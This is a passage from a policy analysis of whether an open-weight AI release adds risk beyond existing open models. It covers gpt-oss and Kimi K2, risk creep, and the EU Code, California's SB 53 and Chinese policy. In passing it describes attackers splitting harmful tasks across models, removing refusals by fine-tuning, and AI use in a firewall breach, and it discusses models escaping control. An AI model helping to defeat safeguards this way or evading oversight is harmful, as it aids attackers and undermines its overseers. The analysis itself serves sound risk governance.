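At these prices, 100 hours of use would cost $200 for gpt-oss-120b and $3,200 for Kimi K2. That difference is trivial for the attacker OpenAI assumed in its tests, who has a seven-figure budget. It matters more to a poor attacker, and so does the work of getting two servers with eight GPUs each to run one model. Renting also leaves a payment record and an account that the provider can close, whereas someone who owns one suitable GPU can use gpt-oss-120b in private. (gpt-oss-20b is easier still to run, but OpenAI's biology comparison was for the larger model.)

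The ratio of 16 to 1 overstates the difference somewhat. OpenAI published gpt-oss in a format that uses about four bits for most parameters, while the Kimi K2 figure is for eight bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight GPUs, though of a type with more memory, as the smallest set-up for a later four-bit version. People can compress models further. Novita AI's *Kimi K2.5 VRAM Requirements* describes a copy of another successor that takes up about 240 gigabytes instead of 600. Part of it can be kept in a computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, though it then runs more slowly. An attacker can also avoid the hardware problem by paying a company that hosts the model, but the company could monitor the requests. The other two rivals were smaller than Kimi K2 and so easier to run.

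So a skilled or well-funded attacker can easily switch between gpt-oss and Kimi K2. Others may find it harder, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help to novices. OpenAI's comparison used only test scores and did not account for this difference between users.

Ease of use also complicates the claim that withholding the model would deprive people of significant benefits. If an equally capable open model already exists, researchers and small companies can use that one, and by the same reasoning the new release adds little benefit. A developer can reply that its model is cheaper and simpler to run, as gpt-oss was, but this helps attackers too. Benefits that attackers don't share, such as a licence that suits businesses or reasoning that is useful to safety researchers, make a better case for releasing a second model.

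The hardware gap could be larger for the next release, since AMD (2026) used eight of its high-memory GPUs to run a single copy of Kimi K3. If a developer released a model that matched K3's hacking ability but fit on one GPU, it would score no higher than K3 on hacking tests, but many more people could run it.

### Can attackers do more with two models than with one?

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the main evidence against the third condition. It studies people who split a harmful task between a capable closed model, which refuses harmful requests, and a weaker open model, which refuses less often. On one set of 300 programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

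The gain varied considerably between pairs. The open model Mixtral succeeded about 25% of the time alone and at best 31% with a closed partner. The method also has weaknesses, since an AI model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, but a jump from 3% to 43% is hard to attribute to judging errors.

Williams and colleagues cite this study to support their view that the third condition is unlikely to hold. The study is strong evidence that testing each model alone can miss a danger, but less direct evidence about two equally capable open models. The pairs in the study worked because one model had the ability and the other did not refuse to help. Once someone has removed the refusals from two open models, any gain from combining them has to come from differences in what they are good at. Such differences probably exist, since different models led on different tests in OpenAI's comparison,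 but Jones and colleagues did not measure how much an attacker would gain from combining models like these.

A new open model can also be more useful to attackers who combine it with a closed one. Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved. OpenAI partly accounted for this problem in closed models by testing a version of o3 without refusals, which it treated as an upper estimate of what someone could extract by splitting up harmful requests. But OpenAI said it had not fully explored combining gpt-oss with other models, which might have raised gpt-oss's scores. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that attackers can use a well-safeguarded closed model to make an open model more dangerous.

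Attackers already use several models at once. In early 2026, someone broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries with the help of several commercial AI services, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*. Amazon's researchers judged the attacker to have low to medium skill. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names DeepSeek and Claude among the models the attacker used to plan attacks and choose targets. The attacker may have used both for convenience, so the case doesn't establish that the two models achieved more together than either would have alone.

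### An equal model that adds half as much risk

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model can add risk without being more capable. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at a certain kind of attack each year. In 20% of them, the attacker uses an existing open model, which raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The number of successful attacks that the model adds in an average year is

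1,000 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.2.

A developer now releases a model that gives exactly the same help but is easier to run. Some people who had been working without AI start using it, and the share of attempts that involve a capable open model rises to 30%. The two models together add

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.3.

The second model therefore adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years on average. This is half of what the first model added. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, the second release would cause 1,000 deaths a year in expectation, even though an equivalence test would find no difference between the models.

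The result depends on how many attackers the new model brings in. If 90% of them already used an open model and this rose to 92%, the release would add 0.02 successes a year. It would add none if everyone who used the new model would otherwise have used the old one. It would add more than 0.1 if some people who had been put off by the difficulty now decided to try, because the number of attempts would rise above 1,000.

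The same method can be used to check the claim that a careful developer's model reduces harm. Suppose the share rises only to 25%, and in 15 of those 25 percentage points the attacker uses the new model with its refusals intact, which halves the help it gives. The other 10 points stay with the old model. The total is then

1,000 × (0.10 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.0005) = 0.175,

which is lower than the original 0.2. A second model can therefore reduce total risk if it draws enough attackers away from the first without attracting many new ones, and if they leave its safeguards in place. With open weights, that last condition is the hardest to rely on.

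A developer can measure how much help a model gives but has little way of finding out what share of attackers use open models. The size of the added risk is therefore very uncertain, even when the comparison of capabilities is excellent.

### Harms that don't depend on an attacker's choice

An attacker usually chooses between models, so a second model can replace the first, but accidents depend on how many people are exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer bad health advice or worsen users' mental health. If a new model brings in more users, these harms can increase even if it is no worse than the existing one, though they need not increase if the users have only switched models.

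The same problem arises with models that might escape human control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two have a 1.99% chance (1 − 0.99²), provided the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another worse. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to laboratories with poor security, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. One laboratory's carelessness would not excuse another's. The comparison fits accidents and loss of control fairly well, but it fits misuse less well, because misuse of one model can replace misuse of another in a way that laboratory leaks cannot.

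A commenter on the post replied that later developers may add much less risk than the first. In their example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe, and the first such AI determines the outcome. One developer then creates a 72% risk of catastrophe, a second adds 14.4 percentage points and a third adds 2.9. This supports part of the case for releasing an equal model, since most of the risk existed before the third developer. But an extra 2.9-point chance of killing everyone is not negligible. The poster accepted that the original estimate was too simple, and added that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology.

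OpenAI's biology comparison could not address any of these harms. A developer that shows its model is no more useful to a bioterrorist than existing open models still needs evidence about accidents and loss of control.

### How small steps add up

The discussion so far has assumed that the new model equals the old one. In practice, developers are more likely to claim that a new model is only slightly better, and these improvements accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 70 on some scale of dangerous ability, open release becomes unacceptable at 100, and each new model scores 5 points higher than the last.

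| Release | Best open model afterwards | Increase over the previous best | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 90 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 100 | 5 | 30 |

The sixth release reaches the danger line, but its developer can truthfully say it added no more than any of the others. If a 5-point increase was acceptable the first time, a test based only on the size of the increase would also allow the sixth release.

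In OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss led the best existing open model by 7.3 points on TroubleshootingBench. Two more advances of that size would take open models past OpenAI's indicative threshold for that test, though passing it would not by itself qualify a model as High.

OpenAI warned of this danger in the paper that compared gpt-oss with its rivals. It wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. It thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. To keep releasing models safely, it expected to need new methods, such as ways to stop people retraining a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences.

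The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the problem "risk creep". Several models may each add too little risk to count as a new danger but together raise it substantially. The Forum also points out that one irresponsible developer can move the baseline for everyone. In the example above, a careless company could publish a model that scores 95 when the previous best was 70. Every other developer could then release a model that scores 95 and report that it adds no risk.

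Williams and colleagues call the gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic and the sudden one a race to the bottom. The gradual version may be harder to stop because each decision looks justified on its own and nobody is responsible for tracking the total risk.

According to *marginal risk is bs*, a developer can also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often. Thirty releases that add 1 point each raise the total by 30 points, the same as six that add 5, and they take the same time if they come five times as often. The post also argues that the number of developers matters, because if ten companies each raise risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. That estimate is right if the companies' contributions add up, for example because each builds on the others' releases, but it is too high if all ten release much the same model, since attackers then gain little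 from the other nine.

Once several equal models are available, each developer can say that withdrawing its own would make no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The comparison is a good argument against treating a company as blameless whenever its own contribution made no difference, but it does not show that withholding one more model would protect anybody.

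When developers calculate the marginal risk of a release, they also usually leave out its effect on later releases, which in principle should count. If the model that scores 75 makes it easier for another company to justify releasing one that scores 80, some of the harm from the second model belongs in the marginal risk of the first. The size of this effect depends on whether other developers would have released their models anyway. A company that never cites marginal risk, for example, may not need a precedent.

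### Absolute limits and fixed baselines

The most direct remedy is to keep an absolute limit alongside the marginal test. A developer with a limit of 100 would refuse the sixth release in the table even though it adds only 5 points. In practice, the developer would need to stop earlier because tests are imprecise. If scores can be off by 5 points, a model that scores 95 may actually be at 100. OpenAI applied such a limit to gpt-oss by requiring even the retrained model to stay below High.

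Another remedy is to measure every model against a baseline fixed at a past date, so that earlier releases count toward the total. If developers allowed an increase of up to 10 points from the starting level of 70, the third release in the table would fail. A fixed baseline still needs a limit on the increase, because without one it only measures how far the risk has risen.

A developer can also use the two kinds of baseline at different stages of a decision. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before considering safeguards. Rivals' behaviour could then affect which safeguards Anthropic required, but not whether the model counted as dangerous.

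Other approaches are weaker. *marginal risk is bs* raises the idea of limiting how fast a developer may increase risk, but notes that nobody seems to have proposed it. This would stop developers from dividing a large increase into many small ones, but open models would still reach a dangerous level of risk, only later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry, and share enough information for others to do the same. This offers little protection for open-weight models, because attackers can remove most of the safeguards. The commitment would also weaken if the industry's standards fell.

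European transport regulators use a principle that resembles the argument from existing models. Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the rule keeps the total risk from rising and may gradually reduce it. Regulators can also take an unsafe train out of service. A new open-weight model, however, is added to the old ones, which remain available.

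The main objection to a fixed baseline or an absolute limit is that neither accounts for what attackers can already get. If a careless developer has published a model that scores 105, and a careful developer has built another with the same score, either remedy would require the careful developer to hold its model back. That would deprive legitimate users of any advantages the second model had without hindering determined attackers, who could use the first. The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard for long unless it is adopted across the whole industry or through an international agreement.

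This objection is strong when the existing model is truly open, well known and easy to use, because GovAI's first two conditions then more or less hold. It is much weaker when the new model would run on a laptop and the existing one needs 16 GPUs. It also does not justify the releases that raised the baseline from 70 to 100. A limit can still prevent harm if developers observe it before anyone has crossed it, but once someone has, its value depends on how many more people the next release would reach.

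A developer could keep the fixed measure without basing every release decision on it. The company behind the sixth release would report that its model scored 5 points more than the best existing model and 30 more than the best model at the start. The company could use the smaller figure to help judge whether attackers would gain much from the release, and governments could use the larger one to work out how much more they needed to spend on defences. If the total increase had already passed the limit, the developer would have to show that its model would not attract new attackers or be dangerous in combination with existing models, and equal test scores cannot show that.

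## Have other developers and lawmakers accepted the comparison?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, then compared it with open models that people could already download. The European Union's rules come close to requiring that kind of retraining, but they give comparison with open models a much smaller role. California's law excludes information that is already public, but not information available only from another AI model.

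The evidence is too patchy to show that gpt-oss set a precedent among developers. Google released its Gemma 4 models on other grounds, and critics say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released new open models soon after gpt-oss without comparable tests.

### What other developers did

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote that OpenAI's recent decision to delay gpt-oss for more safety testing "may set an important precedent" for testing open-weight models before release. They meant testing in general, since the report is dated 30 July 2025, just before gpt-oss came out, and OpenAI had not yet published its comparison with other open models.

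Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel later reported in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability within weeks of the release but had not presented comparable evaluations. This doesn't show that the two companies had rejected the method, because a few weeks is a short time to copy something so laborious.

Google published more about Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google tested the models without safety filters, which is the right condition for an open model because people who download the weights don't have to run them. The models produced "minimal policy violations" and did better on safety than earlier Gemma models.

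A policy violation is an answer that Google doesn't want the model to give. A low count may mean that the model refuses well or that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, but the count doesn't show which. An attacker who retrained the model would remove its refusals but might find missing knowledge harder to restore.

Google says it shares Gemma models only when it is confident "that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". That statement does not mention rivals' models. Google does compare Gemma 4 with other open models to show its quality, reporting that people rated it about as highly as much larger ones. If Gemma 4 also matched larger models in dangerous abilities, comparing scores alone would understate the added risk, because more people can run a small model.

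Two Chinese developers let outsiders test their models before publishing the weights. The joint British and American assessment compared the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with that of GLM-5.2, another open model. OpenAI had made this kind of comparison itself in biology, but unlike OpenAI, the governments did not retrain the model first. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave vetted security partners early access.

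In its November 2026 framework with Concordia AI, Z.AI also endorsed fine-tuning an open model to test it, as OpenAI had done.

| Developer | Model | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | Tests without filters, compared with earlier Gemma models |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Models released within weeks of gpt-oss | No evaluations comparable to OpenAI's, according to critics |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Government tests of hacking, compared with GLM-5.2 and closed models |
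| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Early access for security partners; Z.AI's own hacking scores |
| Mistral | Its models as of July 2025 | A framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing |

The Mistral entry comes from *Beyond the Binary* and predates gpt-oss, so it can't show how the company reacted to OpenAI's example. NVIDIA had published a safety framework by October 2025, but that doesn't show how it tested its Nemotron models. Any of these developers may also have run tests, public or private, that the table leaves out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the documents accompanying open models give too little information to people who have to manage how the models are later used.

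OpenAI itself may not have repeated the argument. Its list of releases includes no open-weight model between 9 July and 4 November 2026. In October 2026 Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, so OpenAI had probably not released a much stronger successor to gpt-oss before July either. OpenAI would have to compare a successor with models such as GLM-5.3, which would make it much easier to show that the successor added little.

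### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code came out on 10 July 2025, less than four weeks before gpt-oss, so it was not a response to OpenAI's example.

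Signatories of the code must try to bring out as much of a model's ability as the attackers they are worried about could, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring malicious fine-tuning, at least if the likely attackers could do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the same standard to eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba.

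The rules on theft require signatories to protect their models, but exempt a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This reasoning resembles Google DeepMind's.

The code's wording is stricter than Google DeepMind's, which covers models that are not "meaningfully different" from existing ones. In the invented example, N scored 55 and the existing open-weight model 54, so N would not be exempt under the code. A model that also scored 54 would not be exempt either, because the code exempts only inferior models.

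The company must also compare its model with a single version of one open model, so it could not cite one that is better at planning and another that is better at troubleshooting. OpenAI's finding that some open model came close to gpt-oss on most tests would not have been enough, even if each of those models had scored slightly higher. But the exemption does not specify which capabilities count, so a company might compare general ability when the main danger is hacking.

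The exemption covers the code's security measures against insiders and the model itself as well as outside thieves, including background checks on staff and sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. An existing open model reduces the incentive to steal a new one, but it doesn't make the new one's escape any safer. An exempt model would still be subject to the code's other commitments on loss of control.

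Developers of open-weight models gain little from the exemption, because their security duties end when they publish the weights. The exemption mainly helps companies with older closed models. Each stronger open release can exempt more of these older models, without anyone having to decide that stealing them would be harmless.

### Does the code allow the comparison for misuse?

The code has no similar exemption from its rules on safeguards against misuse or on whether a model's risk is acceptable. Williams and colleagues read the code as permitting comparison with open models for security, but find it unclear whether the code permits it for safety.

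Several parts of the code count against using the comparison for safety. A signatory may go ahead only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which most naturally means the model's own risks, regardless of what other models are available. It must define measurable levels of risk based on capability and leave a safety margin. Its safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning for the way it plans to release the model. The drafters also wrote an exemption for security and could easily have written one for safety, but did not.

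Similarly, the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A new model can therefore come under the rules because it matches an existing one, which is a reason for leniency in the argument for release.

A company could still find some support for the comparison in the code, which describes chemical and biological risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. If an open model has already lowered those barriers, the company could argue that its own model does not lower them further. Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market.

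The stricter reading seems better supported. A company can use other models to help estimate how likely harm is, but nothing in these commitments lets it drop a safeguard because a rival lacks one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, has no provision allowing this either.

### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference

The code contains another comparison between models, with stricter conditions. A signatory that shows its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. It must still judge the new model's risks acceptable and justify the comparison to the EU's AI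 Office.

A reference model has to meet these conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The company knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
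3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not raise a materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

These conditions suit a company comparing its own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. The developer can use the largest as the reference if it can show that model is safe and it protects the smaller ones similarly.

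A rival's open-weight model could also qualify in principle. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, so it meets the condition on dates even if nobody assessed it under the code. Its weights are public, but a full assessment might need details of its training that DeepSeek has not published. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify, because its owner would have to share the weights.

gpt-oss shows how demanding the benchmark condition is, because it beat R1-0528 on TroubleshootingBench both before and after retraining. The code lets a company disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. OpenAI would have had to show that its lead was of this kind, and the evidence on troubleshooting was too weak for that.

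A truly equal model could fail as well. Suppose two equally capable models take five tests and chance differences on the tests are independent. The new model has an even chance of scoring no higher on each test, so its chance of doing so on all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If the company treats a lead of up to one standard error as negligible, the chance rises to 0.84⁵, or about 42%. Adding questions would not help if the margin shrank with the standard error, but it would if the company could justify a fixed margin, such as 5 points, and made the tests large enough to keep chance differences well within it.

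The code also differs from OpenAI's approach to uncertainty. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was not a significant advance partly by describing it as "within noise" of other models. Under the code, a company must respond to measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so a small test that can't rule out a large difference is a reason for caution.

These rules limit the gradual build-up of risk described earlier. A reference model must have completed the whole assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it because it resembled a reference apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. Each new model is therefore compared with a fully assessed one, or with one from before July 2025, and small increases in risk can't accumulate unnoticed. If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the requirements it had skipped.

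### California's SB 53

The California Legislature passed *California SB 53* (2025) in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

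- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, including the open-weight ones that OpenAI used as a baseline. A developer can therefore exclude advice that is in a textbook or on a website, but not advice that people can get only from DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model.

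This is close to a pre-AI baseline, though it has no fixed date. The law does not make clear whether a public website where someone has posted a model's answers counts as a source other than a foundation model. Websites increasingly contain AI-written text, so the exclusion could slowly widen as models improve.

The exclusion also covers only information. If a new model can break into a company's network by itself, its developer can't exclude that risk on the grounds that hacking instructions are online. For hacking, a model's ability to carry out an attack matters more than the information it gives, so the exclusion is less useful to developers there than in biology.

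A developer could still argue that its model doesn't "materially" contribute to an attack if the attacker would have done just as well with someone else's model. The "material factor" test in Meta's 2026 framework leaves room for a similar argument. In California, the argument is harder to make about information, because lawmakers specifically declined to count other AI models as an existing source. It is somewhat easier to make about hacking, where the law has no such wording.

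| Rule | Can an existing open model reduce what a developer must do? |
|---|---|
| EU code, protection from theft | Yes, if the new model is inferior to it |
| EU code, outside evaluation | Possibly, if it qualifies as a safe reference model |
| EU code, acceptable risk and safeguards against misuse | Unclear, but probably not by itself |
| SB 53, exclusion for public information | No |

### China's debate over open weights

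The Chinese government's decisions affect every developer that makes this argument, because Chinese companies release many of the baseline models. If it restricted open releases, existing models would remain available, but the baseline would probably rise more slowly. A developer could no longer assume that a strong new Chinese model would soon make its own release seem minor by comparison.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster argues that some observers misread the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risks.

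The Chinese government could stop domestic companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have also benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world, helping start-ups attract investment and talent, and challenging the prices that American companies charge. They also suit companies that don't have enough chips both to serve many users and to train their next models.

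Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown. China already monitors online activity closely, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Fear of hacking seems a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China might decide models approaching the risks of Mythos were too dangerous to release openly (Shen, 8 July 2026).

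The release of GLM-5.3 soon partly tested that prediction. Z.AI published the model's weights even though it was nearly as good at developing attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. The authorities may have judged the risk acceptable, or they may not have had a process for judging it in time.

None of the benefits Webster describes depends on showing that a new model adds little to existing open ones. Several require the model to offer something new, since a Chinese model that did not would win few users and little prestige. A Chinese release can therefore raise the baseline even if neither the company nor the government accepts the argument that an American developer later bases on it.

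### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose basing openness on "demonstrated safety". They reject precedent, ideology and commercial pressure as reasons to release a model. Assessors would first determine what a model could do in specific threat scenarios. More capable models would then face stricter conditions, and some might stay closed until their developers showed that they had dealt with the risks.

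They would like formal international standards but expect these to take too long. In the meantime, they want government institutes such as AISI to develop thresholds and publish testing methods. They also recommend safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. In the later opinion article, they add that developers might give the weights of some future models only to verified users for approved purposes.

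Such a safety case could still include a comparison with existing models. The opinion article describes judging whether a model at a given capability level can be released safely "under current conditions", which presumably include what attackers can already download. But the developer would no longer set the requirements it has to meet for that level.

*Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1 to show why common standards are needed. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in biology and kept it closed, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index of capability. The example shows that each company was applying its own standard, but it is weak evidence that R1 was equally dangerous because, as the report acknowledges, the index doesn't correspond to Anthropic's measures of risk.

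In an opinion article, Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing its decision on gpt-oss on "a moving target" and internal frameworks, without external oversight. They are right that the comparison with open models is a moving target, since those models change every few months. But OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below the High capability threshold, which has a fixed baseline in biology.

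They are mostly right about oversight too. METR and SecureBio reviewed the work and improved it, but neither could block the release. A tiered scheme would give outsiders more power only if someone enforced it, and the paper predicts that it would begin with voluntary guidelines.

Limiting the weights to verified users would be hard to enforce, as the spread of Meta's first LLaMA model showed, so this tier would suit models whose leak would be tolerable. Developers could avoid the problem by hosting a model on their own servers for approved users, but then the users would not have the weights.

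### The case against new limits

Opponents of new limits can make their case without showing that open models are harmless. NTIA argued in 2024 that prohibiting the release of weights would make it harder to gather the evidence needed for a good decision. Researchers, regulators and companies would learn less about the technology, while the balance of risks and benefits might change.

This argument is strongest when the possible harm is modest and researchers can learn something from an open model that they couldn't learn from a closed one. It is weaker for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, because the evidence would come too late. Developers can also give outside researchers deep access to an unreleased model, as OpenAI did on a small scale with SecureBio. Such access would let researchers answer some of the most urgent questions before release, but it wouldn't replace thousands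 of people experimenting freely.

Limits would also hurt people with no interest in causing harm. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that open models help start-ups and researchers, particularly outside the richest countries, though it found little direct evidence of how much they add to the economy. It cites an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy. This suggests that openness can be valuable, but open science includes much more than AI models, so the estimate can't show how much a limit on the most capable models would cost.

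A limit in one country may also send users to another country's models. If American developers had to hold back their models and Chinese developers did not, attackers could still download Kimi or GLM, and many legitimate users would switch to them. This is a serious objection to a national limit on models that only match foreign ones, but a weaker objection to a limit on models well ahead of anything available abroad.
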